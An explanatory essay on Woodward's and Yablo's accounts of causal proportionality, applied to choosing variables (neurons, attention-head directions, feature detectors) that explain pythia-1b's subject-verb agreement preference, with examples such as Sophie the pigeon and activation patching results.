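# Woodward's account of causal proportionality and the choice of variables for explaining a language model's outputs

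## What an intervention, a cause variable and a logit are

Proportionality is a standard for comparing true causal explanations of the same effect. One may be less informative than another because it describes the cause too narrowly or too broadly for that effect. The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the notion in 1992. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, later rebuilt it within interventionism, the view that X causes Y when changing X in the right way would change Y. In Woodward's version, the better explanation is the one whose variables show more fully what the effect depends on.

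Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a competent language model scores "are" above "is" as the next word. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces this preference inside pythia-1b, a small open model, and its findings allow several descriptions of where the preference comes from. One lists 18 neurons (single computing units, each with a numerical output) and one attention head, a component that carries information from one word to a later one. A second uses only a direction in that head's output, meaning a weighted sum of the output's 256 numbers treated as a single quantity. Ten of the 18 neurons respond strongly to plural subjects and much less to singular ones, so a third could refer to a plural detector that is either on or off. A fourth could list every neuron in the model, 8,192 in each of 16 layers, for every word of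 the sentence. All four describe the same computation, and the problem is to decide which of them explains the preference.

### Variables and interventions

Woodward's framework starts from variables, meaning quantities with at least two possible values. A neuron's output can take a continuous range of values, while the plural detector has only two values, on and off. The cause variable is the one that an explanation cites, and the effect variable is the one whose values need explaining. Here the effect variable could be the score of "are" minus the score of "is".

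Setting a variable is different from observing it. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms, so anyone who sees the needle drop has reason to expect a storm. But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't affect the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) to show that someone has set X to the value x. If X is the barometer reading and Y is whether a storm comes, then P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y), while P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y).

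The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a "surgical" change in X, one that can change Y only through X. Woodward's definition has four conditions that ensure this.

- The intervention takes over X completely, so that X's usual causes no longer influence it.
- It does not reach Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial breaks this condition if the mere act of handing out pills helps patients recover.
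- Nothing that causes the intervention also affects Y by another route. This excludes an experimenter who checks the air pressure before deciding where to put the needle.
- The other causes of Y keep their values, apart from those that lie on the path from X to Y.

Few objects of study meet these conditions as easily as a neural network. A researcher can halt the computation at a chosen point, overwrite one number and let the rest run. The new value doesn't depend on the earlier layers, and it can affect the output only through later steps that use it. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner argue for studying language models this way rather than relying on probes, which are separate classifiers that researchers train to detect some property from a network's internal activity. A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the property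 it detects. They compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that would hardly show that the pond represents the word.

An intervention on a coarse variable simultaneously changes the lower-level state that realizes it. For example, switching the plural detector on means giving its ten neurons particular outputs. Woodward (2022) accepts this in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, since if an intervention had to hold the lower-level state fixed, every higher-level variable would be causally inert.

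### A minimal condition for causation

In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) uses interventions to state a condition for causation, labelled (M*). X causes Y in background circumstances B if and only if X has two distinct values x₁ and x₂, Y has two distinct values y₁ and y₂, and some intervention that changed X from x₁ to x₂ would change Y from y₁ to y₂. One pair of values and one intervention are enough, and the change in Y can be any size. Woodward presents (M*) as a minimal condition because many claims can satisfy it and still differ in how much they explain.

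Yablo illustrates the difference with Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets of any shade and at nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could say she pecked because it was red or because it was scarlet, and in Woodward's terms these explanations use different cause variables. RED takes the values red and not red, and SCARLET takes the values scarlet and not scarlet. The effect variable in both cases is PECK, with the values peck and not peck. Changing the target from red to some other color stops the pecking, so RED causes PECK. Changing SCARLET to not scarlet by making the target blue also stops the pecking, so SCARLET satisfies (M*) too. Woodward counts both claims as true, but the scarlet claim is the worse explanation because, as he puts it in the blog post *Proportionality*, it fails to convey that Sophie would have pecked at other shades of red.

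Woodward considers a stricter alternative to (M*), called (M**), which requires some pair of values such that every intervention changing X from the first to the second changes Y in the same way. This makes the scarlet claim false, since someone could make the target not scarlet by painting it maroon, and Sophie would still peck. But (M**) still concerns a single pair of values, so a variable with three values can satisfy it through the first two while we learn nothing from the claim about the third. Many causal claims that people ordinarily accept also fail (M**). Woodward sees no clear sense in which either condition is the correct one, and mostly works with (M*). Neither condition determines which true claim explains best.

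### From text to logits

To ask the same question about a language model, we need to know what variables it contains. A model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. In Millière and Buckner's example, "camembert" might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". The model then turns each token into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In pythia-1b, each list has 2,048 numbers.

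Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, which move information between positions in the text. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately and contains the neurons. Neither part replaces the list that it receives. Each computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so that what travels up through the model is a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. In symbols, if rᵢ is the stream at some position after layer i, and aᵢ and mᵢ are what the attention part and the MLP add there, then

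rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ,

where r₀ is the embedding. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one text position, whether in the stream or inside one of the parts.

In the keys example, the subject's number is available at "keys", but the model has to pick a verb at "cabinet". *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that only the last position has access to the whole input, because each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model therefore has to move the information that the subject is plural from the second token to the fifth. In pythia-1b, a head in one of the late layers moves most of this information, and this is the head that Yao and colleagues include in their description.

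The design of the network leaves open which variables we should use to describe it. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate the space of 2,048 numbers, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves identically. The 700th number in the stream is therefore no more natural a unit than any other weighted sum of the 2,048. Neurons are different because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is why neurons make compact descriptions possible. That is a reason to take neurons seriously as candidates, but it doesn't show that a neuron is the right size of variable for explaining a verb.

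After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state of the stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the formula: the logit of a token w is the final state r times the column u for that token, z(w) = r · u(w). (Models usually rescale r just before this step, which the formula leaves out.) It follows that the logit difference between "are" and "is" is

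z(are) − z(is) = r · (u(are) − u(is)),

which is itself a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation, and so a direction.

A function called softmax then converts logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Since the total is the same for every token, it drops out when we compare two of them:

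log p(are) − log p(is) = z(are) − z(is).

A logit difference is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Over 192 test pairs of the keys-and-cabinet kind, pythia-1b's logit for the correct verb is on average 3.48 higher than its logit for the wrong one. Since e to the power 3.48 is about 32, the model typically gives the correct form about 32 times the probability of the wrong one.

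Logits also suit Woodward's framework better than the model's actual words do. Woodward assumes for convenience that the systems he discusses are deterministic, and adds that (M*) extends to chancy systems if we ask whether an intervention would change the probability distribution of Y. Logits do not need this extension, because once the weights and the input are fixed, each layer's activations determine the next layer's, and the last layer's determine the logits. Chance enters afterwards, when the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so identical logits can produce "are" on one run and "is" on another. Commercial services also add some noise, which Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces mainly to server load. The number of requests a server handles at once affects the order in which it adds numbers, and this slightly changes the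 results through rounding. A researcher who runs the same batch twice on the same machine and software avoids this noise.

### Many true causes of one preference

Woodward's 2018 paper does not discuss language models, but (M*) is straightforward to apply to one, and by that criterion a great many variables are causes. Yao and colleagues ran pythia-1b on a sentence while replacing some of its activations with their values from the matching sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number, a technique called activation patching. When they replaced the 18 neurons and the head, the average logit difference fell from 3.48 to −2.29, so the model favored the wrong verb by about ten to one. When they replaced only the direction in the head's output, it fell to −1.50, or between four and five to one. Swapping the subject noun gives −3.48. By (M*), the set of neurons with the head and the direction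 are therefore both causes of the preference. Yao and colleagues did not treat the plural detector as an on/off variable, but it would also qualify if some way of switching it changes the logit difference at all.

The same choice arises in other models. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found a subject-number direction in Google's Gemma 2B. They derived it from English sentences and added it to the output of one head while the model processed Spanish sentences with singular subjects, which made the predicted Spanish verb plural. They also found a single late neuron in the same model, number 2069, that promotes plural verb forms when its output is positive and singular forms when it is negative. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to reproduce nearly all of the logit difference on a set of agreement tasks. They got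 descriptions of about the same size using learned features, which come from training a second network to re-express activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) mapped circuits in which some such features respond to the number of a noun and others, later in the network, promote the matching verb form.

All of these candidates came out of a search for things that matter to the verb, but (M*) is just as easy to satisfy for variables that nobody searched for. Suppose we push the final activation of pythia-1b a little way along a random direction. By the formula for the logit difference, and leaving the rescaling aside, the push changes the difference unless it is perpendicular to u(are) − u(is), which a random direction almost never is. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the effect would typically be about 1/45 of the effect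 of an equally long push in the best direction (45 is roughly the square root of 2,048). (M*) sets no minimum effect, so the random direction is still a cause of the preference. The best direction is also a cause, but it is a poor explanation for a different reason, which is that at the final layer it is little more than a restatement of the logit difference.

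## What Woodward requires of a cause variable

(M*) counts even a random direction in the final activation as a cause of the verb preference, so we need another criterion for choosing between causes. In a 2008 paper on mental causation, Woodward first proposed ranking the variables that satisfy (M*) by how well they fit the effect. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, Rubenstein's survey of the different theories, repeats one of that paper's examples. A platform that can bear up to 1,000 kg collapses when someone puts 1,600 kg on it. A weight of 1,600 kg did cause the collapse, but we learn more from the claim that a weight above 1,000 kg caused it, because that claim also implies that the platform would have collapsed under 1,200 kg but not under 900 kg.

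Woodward gave a formal definition of proportionality in 2010 and replaced it in 2018 in response to two counterexamples. His 2021 book *Causation with a Human Face* restates the new definition with an explicit stopping point. The change matters for neural networks because they contain a great many variables that carry more detail than the effect depends on, and the two definitions treat such variables differently.

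### The 2010 condition

Woodward's 2010 definition, (P), describes an ideal that causal claims can meet to different degrees. It starts from a systematic pattern of dependence, in which interventions that set the cause variable to different values lead to different values of the effect. (M*) requires only a single pair of values. Two clauses in (P) then describe what the pattern should be like.

Clause (a) requires the claim to convey, explicitly or implicitly, accurate information about the conditions under which each value of the effect occurs. RED does this for PECK. SCARLET does worse, because "not scarlet" covers both maroon, which Sophie the pigeon pecks at, and blue, which she ignores. According to *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, the more important fault in the scarlet explanation is that "not scarlet" is too general, although philosophers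 usually describe the explanation as too specific.

Clause (b) requires the claim to convey only information of this kind. Woodward takes this to mean that we must not describe the cause in a way that gives it alternative values that make no difference to the effect. Suppose we describe the target by its exact hue, in degrees from 0 to 360 around the color wheel. If 5 degrees and 6 degrees are both shades of red, changing the target from one to the other has no effect on Sophie. The hue variable includes a huge number of such distinctions, and clause (b) rules out this redundancy.

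Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, condenses the two clauses into one requirement, that the values of the cause variable match the values of the effect variable one to one. The two values of RED pair off with the two values of PECK. Exact hue fails the requirement because it has more values than PECK. On this reading, (P) makes precise the old idea that a good cause is "just enough" for its effect.

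### Two counterexamples

Franklin-Hall noticed that most discussions of Sophie leave the alternatives unstated. If we say that a scarlet target caused the pecking, we haven't said what color the target would have been otherwise. People tend to fill in "not scarlet", and then the claim fails because Sophie also pecks at maroon targets. Franklin-Hall instead uses a variable V with only two values, scarlet and cyan (a greenish blue). Sophie pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan, so V and PECK are related one-to-one. V conveys accurate information about both of its values, and neither value is redundant, so it satisfies (P) just as well as RED does.

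An explanation in terms of V is still plainly worse, because it omits what Sophie would do at a target of any color other than scarlet or cyan, such as maroon, green or purple. V satisfies even (M**), the stricter condition for causation, because every way of changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking.

The same trick works for any event, whether or not color is involved. The variable's first value is the actual state of the event's cause, described as finely as one likes. The second is some equally fine-grained state that would have led to a different outcome, which must exist if the event depends on anything at all. In Franklin-Hall's example, a car crashes on a bend at 50 mph and would have been safe at any speed up to 30 mph. A variable with the values "50 mph" and "20 mph" satisfies (P), and so does one with the values "over 30 mph" and "not over 30 mph". She concludes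 that (P) gives no basis for choosing between levels of description.

Her recipe also works inside a language model, although she does not discuss one. Suppose a variable has only two values, the exact final activations that pythia-1b computes for "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". If the effect variable is which of the two verbs gets the higher logit, and the model favors the correct verb both times, the values of the two variables match one-to-one. But we learn nothing about any other sentence. An activation patching experiment on a single pair of sentences also compares only two states, so on its own it supports a claim about only those two sentences. Averaging over many pairs, as Yao and colleagues did, supports a claim about more sentences.

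One could reply that V does violate clause (a) if "the conditions" means all the conditions. Franklin-Hall suspects that defenders of proportionality had something like this in mind, and she quotes an earlier remark of Woodward's that citing red informs us about "the full range of conditions" for pecking. She therefore distinguishes the requirement as written from what its defenders intended. She calls the missing condition exhaustivity, meaning that the values of the cause variable should together cover every circumstance that might bring about the effect or its absence. She also argues that exhaustivity would favor variables that merge unrelated causes. Woodward accepts that V satisfies (P) as he wrote it.

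The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober raised the other problem in 2012. Their target was a simpler formulation, on which a proportional cause says no more than is necessary to bring about the effect. They imagined two numerical variables, X and Y, related by a function that sends both X = 3 and X = 22 to Y = 6, and sends other values of X elsewhere. One function that does this is

Y = 6 + (X − 3)(22 − X),

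which climbs until X is 12.5 and then comes down again. Suppose X is 3 and Y is therefore 6. Changing X to 4 would raise Y to 24, so X clearly makes a difference. But X = 3 wasn't necessary for Y = 6, because X = 22 would have done as well. If proportionality were a condition for causation, we would have to deny that X = 3 caused Y = 6, which seems absurd.

Woodward never treated proportionality as a condition for causation, so he didn't have to answer the example, but he concedes that it counts against clause (b). The values 3 and 22 are alternative states of the cause that produce the same effect, so clause (b) implies that the law is a worse explanation than it would be if it were one-to-one. Woodward sees no reason to accept this. In many ordinary laws, the effect rises and then falls, or levels off, as the cause increases, and this doesn't make the laws worse explanations.

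This objection is particularly damaging if we want to explain logits. The logit difference is a single number computed from the 2,048 numbers in the final activation, so infinitely many activations produce each of its values. The formula for the logit difference would therefore count as less proportional under clause (b), even though it is exact.

The two counterexamples need different repairs. Adding exhaustivity to (P) would fix the problem with the scarlet/cyan variable, but the Shapiro–Sober function would still violate the ban on redundancy, so Woodward rewrote the definition.

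### False dependence, omission and (P*)

The new version starts from two ways a causal claim can be deficient. It may assert a dependence that does not exist, which Woodward calls falsity and we can call false dependence. Or it may omit a dependence that does exist. In the blog post *Proportionality*, he illustrates false dependence with the claim that Sophie pecked because the target was some color or other. This is false because it implies that she would peck at a target of any color. The scarlet claim illustrates omission. Ordinary interventionist conditions already exclude claims that get the results of interventions wrong, so in his view the distinctive contribution of proportionality is to count omissions as deficiencies too.

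The 2018 replacement, (P*), applies to causal claims about the same effect E that use different variables and all satisfy a minimal condition like (M*). Under (P*), other things being equal, we should prefer the claims that more fully represent the patterns of dependence that hold with respect to E.

We have to fix the effect variable E and its possible values before comparing cause variables. In Sophie's case, E is PECK, which has two values, so a variable that accounts for the difference between pecking and not pecking is enough. The same variable might do badly if we wanted to explain how hard she pecks.

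The comparison is also essential. Considered alone, the claim about scarlet and cyan tells us everything about how pecking depends on V. We find out that something is missing only when we compare V with RED, which captures dependences that V misses. We can't use (P*) to assess a variable in isolation, so the results depend on which alternative variables somebody has thought of.

Woodward (2021) keeps this structure in *Chapter 8*. Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, quotes the core of the definition, which compares candidate cause variables V₁ to Vₙ for one effect E. One choice of variable satisfies proportionality better than another to the extent that the claims we can make with it avoid falsity and omission. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, quote a further clause. It says that a variable does better by representing more of the dependences,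 but once we have specified what every possible value of E depends on, further detail does not make the variable more proportional.

Their example is a lightbulb that is either on or off. A two-position switch completely determines its state. A ten-position dial could also control the bulb, with five positions guaranteeing that it is on and five that it is off. Unlike the switch, the dial has redundant positions, but both allow complete control over the bulb, so both fully satisfy the 2021 definition. Without the stopping point, the dial might seem to do better because it has more positions to describe.

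According to Woodward, a cause variable in a deterministic system can reach the stopping point only if the function from it to the effect variable is onto, which means that every value of the effect results from at least one value of the cause. A variable with two values can produce at most two values of the effect, so the plural detector, if we treat it as simply on or off, can't fully account for the logit difference, which takes a continuous range of values. It could meet this requirement for a two-valued effect, such as which verb gets the higher logit.

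(P*) applies only to explanations that somebody has produced. To represent a dependence, in Woodward's sense, an explanation must show explicitly what would happen to E if the cause changed. He mentions Richard Feynman, who said in the mid-1950s that he didn't understand why superconductivity occurs. Feynman had helped to create the theory that governs the electrons involved, and superconductivity could presumably be derived from it in principle. But he lacked an account that showed which factors superconductivity depends on, and Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer won the Nobel Prize for supplying one.

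Woodward's examples don't settle how this applies to a language model, whose weights and code already fix how every logit depends on every neuron. He allows that a derivation can count as displayed even if no human can follow it. That might favor the weights, but one must also be able to read off the dependence, which is hard to do from a file of about a billion numbers.

### Redundancy is no longer a fault

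Woodward's 2018 definition of proportionality drops the 2010 definition's ban on redundancy. Let G be a variable that records the exact shade of the target, anywhere in the spectrum, and let F be the function that assigns "peck" to every shade of red and "not peck" to everything else. Woodward says that explaining Sophie's behavior by G together with F satisfies (P*) just as well as explaining it by RED. The most he would say against G is that it is a less economical representation. He describes proportionality as permitting coarse-grained variables without requiring them. Rubenstein objects that this removes any preference for generality.

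F is essential here. If we say only that the target had a hue of 5 degrees and Sophie pecked, we have omitted almost everything, including what she would have done at 6 degrees. Hitchcock makes the structure explicit with a picture hook that supports up to 20 pounds and a picture that weighs 32. He writes the explanation in three lines:

W = 32
F = g(W)
F = 1

W is the weight in pounds, and F (here a variable, unlike Woodward's function) is 1 if the picture falls and 0 if it doesn't. The function g equals 1 for weights above 20 and 0 otherwise. The first line records what happened, and the second describes how falling depends on weight. Hitchcock argues that philosophers had assumed the description of the cause must do both. On that assumption, "32 pounds" looks too specific because it doesn't mention the threshold. When g gives the threshold separately, stating the exact weight is not a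 problem. Woodward agreed in his reply that this format captures the dependence equally well.

The same holds for the longest description of pythia-1b's verb preference, which lists the output of every neuron for every word. Like "W = 32" without the second line, the list alone specifies the network's state but not how the logit difference would change if that state were different. Adding the function from those outputs to the logits supplies this information, and the list's length then does not violate (P*).

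Three labels from Rubenstein's survey clarify what each version requires. They describe the equation that links a cause variable to its effect, and the platform provides an example of each.

- An equation is exhaustive to the extent that it covers the relevant range of situations. A variable with only the values "1,600 kg" and "800 kg" does badly, since it covers no other weight.
- It is accurate to the extent that it holds in the situations it covers. If the values are "1,600 kg" and "not 1,600 kg", the equation covers every weight, but it wrongly predicts that the platform will survive 1,300 kg.
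- It is parsimonious to the extent that different values of the cause go with different values of the effect. A variable that gives the exact weight in kilograms can be exhaustive and accurate, but it isn't parsimonious, because every weight above 1,000 kg has the same result.

The variable with the values "more than 1,000 kg" and "not more than 1,000 kg" does well on all three demands. Rubenstein finds all three in Woodward's work as a whole, and says that Woodward gave up parsimony in 2018. Franklin-Hall's example shows that the wording of (P) did not guarantee exhaustivity. So (P), read literally, demands accuracy and parsimony, while (P*) demands accuracy and exhaustivity. The table applies (P) and (P*) to the Sophie example, with PECK as the effect throughout.

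| Cause variable | Exhaustive | Accurate | Parsimonious | Judged by (P) | Judged by (P*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red / not red | Yes | Yes | Yes | Satisfies both clauses | Satisfies it fully |
| Scarlet / not scarlet | Yes | No: she also pecks at maroon | Yes | Fails clause (a) | Worse than red / not red |
| Scarlet / cyan | No: two colors only | Yes | Yes | Satisfies both clauses | Worse than red / not red, through omission |
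| Exact hue, with its mapping to pecking | Yes | Yes | No: all reds have one result | Fails clause (b) | Satisfies it fully |

The two definitions agree about the first two variables and disagree about the last two. (P) ranks scarlet/cyan equally with red/not red and rules out exact hue, while (P*) does the reverse.

The fault in the scarlet/not scarlet row depends on how we interpret the claim. If it means that Sophie pecks at scarlet targets and at no others, it asserts a false dependence. If it means only what (M*) requires, that some way of making the target not scarlet would stop the pecking, it is true but leaves out which ways would work. Woodward prefers the second interpretation, but RED is the better variable on either.

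### Why proportionality comes in degrees

Claims differ in how much they leave out. Suppose, using invented figures, that red takes up 30 of the 360 degrees of hue, including 5 for scarlet, and that cyan takes up 10 degrees elsewhere. With the scarlet/cyan variable, we know what Sophie does at 15 degrees of hue but not at the other 345. A variable with the values red and cyan would cover 40 degrees and leave out 320. RED covers all 360. All three claims about the effect are true, and each is more proportional than the one before.

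Woodward infers that proportionality cannot be a condition of truth, since a claim is either true or false and these three claims differ in how proportional they are. The Shapiro–Sober case had already made it unattractive to call a claim false just because its cause was more specific than necessary. In the abstract of his 2021 chapter, Woodward writes only that more proportional claims will "sometimes" be more informative, and that this gives us a defeasible reason to prefer them, one that other considerations can outweigh.

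The three claims about Sophie are easy to rank because each contains everything in the one before it. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* explains Woodward's preference for red/not red over scarlet/cyan in the same way, since the red claim also represents whatever dependence the scarlet/cyan claim represents accurately. Scarlet/cyan and maroon/green can't be ranked this way because each covers colors that the other leaves out. We could count degrees of hue, but the result would depend on which hues are relevant. A count over the whole color wheel may favor maroon/green because green is a wide band, while a count over the paints in the laboratory may favor scarlet/cyan. (P*) doesn't include a scale for "more fully." According to Kinney and Lombrozo, the 2021 book offers a measure for chancy systems only when the cause and the effect have two values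 each. A logit difference is neither chancy nor two-valued, so anyone who wants to rank candidate cause variables for it by degree of proportionality has to choose a measure.

It is also unclear how to weigh falsity against omission. With the same invented figures, the claim that Sophie pecks at scarlet and at nothing else is wrong about 25 degrees of hue and right about 335. The scarlet/cyan claim isn't wrong about any, but it leaves out 345. Woodward's blog post suggests that a false claim is excluded before any comparison. But the 2021 definition ranks variables by the extent to which their claims avoid both falsity and omission, which suggests that a small error might be tolerable. This hardly matters for pigeons, because RED beats both alternatives, but it matters more for a language model, where most claims short enough to state are slightly wrong somewhere.

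### Wrong grain and missing variables

A causal diagram can omit a real dependence or include a false one even when its variables are well chosen. Woodward's example is smoking, which causes both lung cancer and yellow fingers, while neither of those causes the other. A diagram with a single arrow from smoking to yellow fingers omits the dependence of lung cancer on smoking. It needs another variable and another arrow, which no finer or coarser version of "smoking" would provide. An arrow from yellow fingers to lung cancer would represent a false dependence, but again the variables themselves would be fine.

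Woodward reserves the word "proportionality" for failures that come from the choice of variable, especially variables of the wrong grain, such as SCARLET. He admits that this boundary is somewhat arbitrary, since a representation with a missing arrow has the same underlying defect of omitting a dependence that exists. He draws the boundary there mainly to stay consistent with the existing literature.

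Franklin-Hall's definition of distinct variables helps us tell whether an explanation describes a cause at the wrong grain or leaves out a variable. She calls two variables distinct if their values can vary independently as a matter of logic and metaphysics, even if one happens to cause the other. The state of a road (wet or dry) and the mood of a driver (angry or serene) are distinct, and a crash may depend on both. A car's exact speed and whether it is over 30 mph are not distinct, because a car can't travel at 50 mph without exceeding 30. They describe the same thing at different grains, so choosing between them is a question of proportionality in Woodward's narrow sense, whereas an explanation that leaves out the driver's mood is missing a variable.

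Both problems can arise in explaining pythia-1b's choice of verb. If we replace the outputs of the ten neurons that respond to plural subjects with a single on/off detector, we change the grain. The detector isn't distinct from the outputs, since they determine whether it is on. We can recover anything this leaves out, such as the difference between a strong response and a weak one, by giving the detector more values. The patching results have a gap that a finer description can't close. Replacing the 18 neurons and the attention head moved the average logit difference most of the way to the value it reaches when the subject noun itself is swapped, but left it 1.19 short. The remainder must come from parts of the network outside this set, so we can account for it only by adding more components to the explanation.

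## How Woodward's requirement differs from Yablo's

Woodward took the idea that a cause should fit its effect from Yablo, as well as the example of Sophie the pigeon, but the two philosophers use the idea for different purposes. Yablo wanted to explain how a thought can move a body when the state of the brain already seems enough to cause the movement. The thought and the brain state occur in the same place at the same time, and Yablo's definition gives us a way to choose which is the cause. Woodward wanted a standard for choosing variables. Both prefer to explain Sophie's pecking by the color red, but they can disagree about whether an exact activation in a language model causes anything.

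### Yablo's definition

Yablo compares properties that differ in how specific they are. Scarlet is one way of being red, and red is one way of being colored. Philosophers call the more general property in each pair the determinable and the more specific one the determinate, so red is a determinable of scarlet and a determinate of colored.

*Proportionality in Causation, Part I* sets out Yablo's 1997 definition of proportionality, which rests on a relation called screening off. A property C screens off another property D from an effect E if E would still have occurred with C present and D absent. Yablo uses this relation to define two more terms.

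- C is enough for E if C screens off all of its determinates from E. Nothing more specific was needed.
- C is required by E if none of C's determinables screens it off from E. Nothing more general would have done.

C is proportional to E if it is both enough for E and required by it.

Suppose Sophie has just pecked at a scarlet target. If the target had been red but not scarlet, it might have been maroon, and she would still have pecked. Red therefore screens off scarlet. It also screens off every other shade of red, so red is enough for the pecking. If the target had been colored but not red, it might have been blue, and Sophie would have ignored it, so colored doesn't screen off red. As long as no other determinable of red does either, red is also required, and hence proportional. Scarlet is not required, because red screens it off, and colored is not enough, because whether Sophie pecks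 depends on which color the target is.

Yablo's 1992 paper included two further conditions. According to Harbecke's *Causal Proportionality as an Ontic and Epistemic Concept* (2021), one requires that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, and the other that the cause was sufficient for the effect. Rubenstein's survey treats both as redundant.

### Where the definitions diverge

Yablo's definition applies to properties or events, which are either present or absent, while Woodward's applies to variables with any number of values. We could use Yablo's test to find out whether a neuron's strong response was enough for "are" to outscore "is". But to learn how the logit difference between the two words changes with the neuron's output, we would have to repeat the test for each value and combine the results.

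Yablo compares a property only with its own determinables and determinates (more general or more specific versions of it), while Woodward compares any variables that satisfy (M*) for the same effect. In pythia-1b, the direction in the attention head's output is not a more general or more specific version of the 18 neurons, so Yablo's definition doesn't cover this comparison, but Woodward's (P*) does.

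Yablo deliberately restricts the comparison. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, he considers a stronger demand, superproportionality, on which a cause must screen off every other candidate and no other candidate may screen it off. But causes usually work through intermediate steps. Once the last step has happened, whether the earlier ones did makes no difference, so the last step screens them off. Yablo finds materials for this argument in Bertrand Russell, and concludes that superproportionality would leave only causes that are simultaneous with their effects. It would also tend to eliminate every candidate. If each candidate is as likely as not to screen off any other, there is a 94 percent chance that none of four candidates survives.

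In a transformer, the logits depend on earlier layers only through the final activation, so the final activation screens off everything before it. Under superproportionality, neither the subject noun nor the neurons that respond to it would count as causes of the verb preference.

Under Yablo's definition, a cause is either proportional to its effect or not, whereas Woodward treats proportionality as a matter of degree and says this departs from Yablo. The contrast is less sharp in Yablo's prose, where he often calls one candidate cause "more proportional" than another, but his definition provides no scale for such comparisons.

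The most important difference is whether proportionality determines which candidates are causes. Vaassen (2022), in *Halfway Proportionality*, describes the principle associated with Yablo as setting up a "cut-throat competition" in which more and less specific candidates can't both be causes. For Woodward, everything that satisfies (M*) is a cause, and proportionality ranks the true causal claims by how much they explain.

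Yablo's and Woodward's requirements have different consequences for the Shapiro–Sober function, which maps both X = 3 and X = 22 to Y = 6. Suppose again that X is 3. X then also has the property of being either 3 or 22. If X had this property without being 3, it would be 22, and Y would still be 6. The property therefore screens off X = 3, and if proportionality is necessary for causation, X = 3 did not cause Y = 6. For Woodward, X = 3 is still a cause, and the function satisfies (P*) because it gives the value of Y for every X.

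Someone who prefers the competition could reply that "3 or 22" isn't a genuine property. Vaassen defends a restriction to reasonably natural properties, meaning those that belong together for some reason other than having the same effect. One proposal measures a property's naturalness by how short its definition is in the vocabulary of fundamental physics. This would exclude many artificial combinations, but the competition would still fail in simpler cases. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, and also because he drank poison. Poison is a legitimate category, and he would have died of a different poison too, so drinking poison screens off drinking hemlock, and the strict principle implies that the hemlock did not kill him. Vaassen concludes that we should keep the demand that a cause be enough for its effect and drop the demand that it be required.

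Woodward has another argument against artificial variables that combine separate causes. Franklin-Hall imagines that Sophie also pecks when someone tickles her chin or electrically stimulates her cerebellum. We could define a single variable that is true if the target is red, her chin is tickled, or her cerebellum is stimulated. Woodward objects that this conceals dependences. A blindfold would stop Sophie from pecking at red targets but wouldn't stop her from pecking when tickled, and we can represent that only if color and tickling are separate variables. Under (P*), the combined variable is therefore the worse choice, and Woodward doesn't have to say how natural it is.

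### Truth, explanation and conversation

Rubenstein distinguishes three senses in which a proportional causal claim might be preferable.

On the metaphysical reading, proportionality affects whether a causal claim is true. The simplest version, which Christian List and Peter Menzies hold, makes proportionality a necessary condition for causation, so the scarlet claim is false. Touborg leaves open whether proportionality is necessary, but argues that those who think it is should relativize it to a domain of events.

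Woodward accepts the epistemic reading, on which the scarlet claim can be true but explains less than the red one. He regards every true causal claim as explanatory to some extent.

The pragmatic reading concerns what it is appropriate to say. Thomas Bontly traces the preference for proportional claims to Paul Grice's rule that speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. If we tell someone that Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet, we falsely suggest that the shade mattered, even if the claim itself is true. Rubenstein reports Cei Maslen's objection that the more specific claim doesn't always contain more information. If causes are sufficient for their effects, the claim that Sophie pecked because the target was red implies that any shade of red would make her peck, and we can't infer this from the claim about scarlet.

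Maslen's objection fits well with Woodward's view that the scarlet claim is deficient because of what it omits. Woodward also stresses that this deficiency is not just a matter of conversation. Our interests determine which effect we want to explain, and our abilities limit which explanations we can produce. But he thinks it is an objective fact about a given explanation whether it displays a certain dependence.

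### Did Yablo think the scarlet claim is false?

Commentators disagree about whether Yablo makes proportionality necessary for a causal claim to be true. In 2018 Woodward wrote that Yablo does not, citing page 277 of the 1992 paper, and Rubenstein calls the opposite reading erroneous. Yet in the 2021 blog post *Proportionality*, Woodward reports that Yablo considers the red claim true and the scarlet claim false. Vaassen also counts Yablo among those who defend proportionality as a necessary condition.

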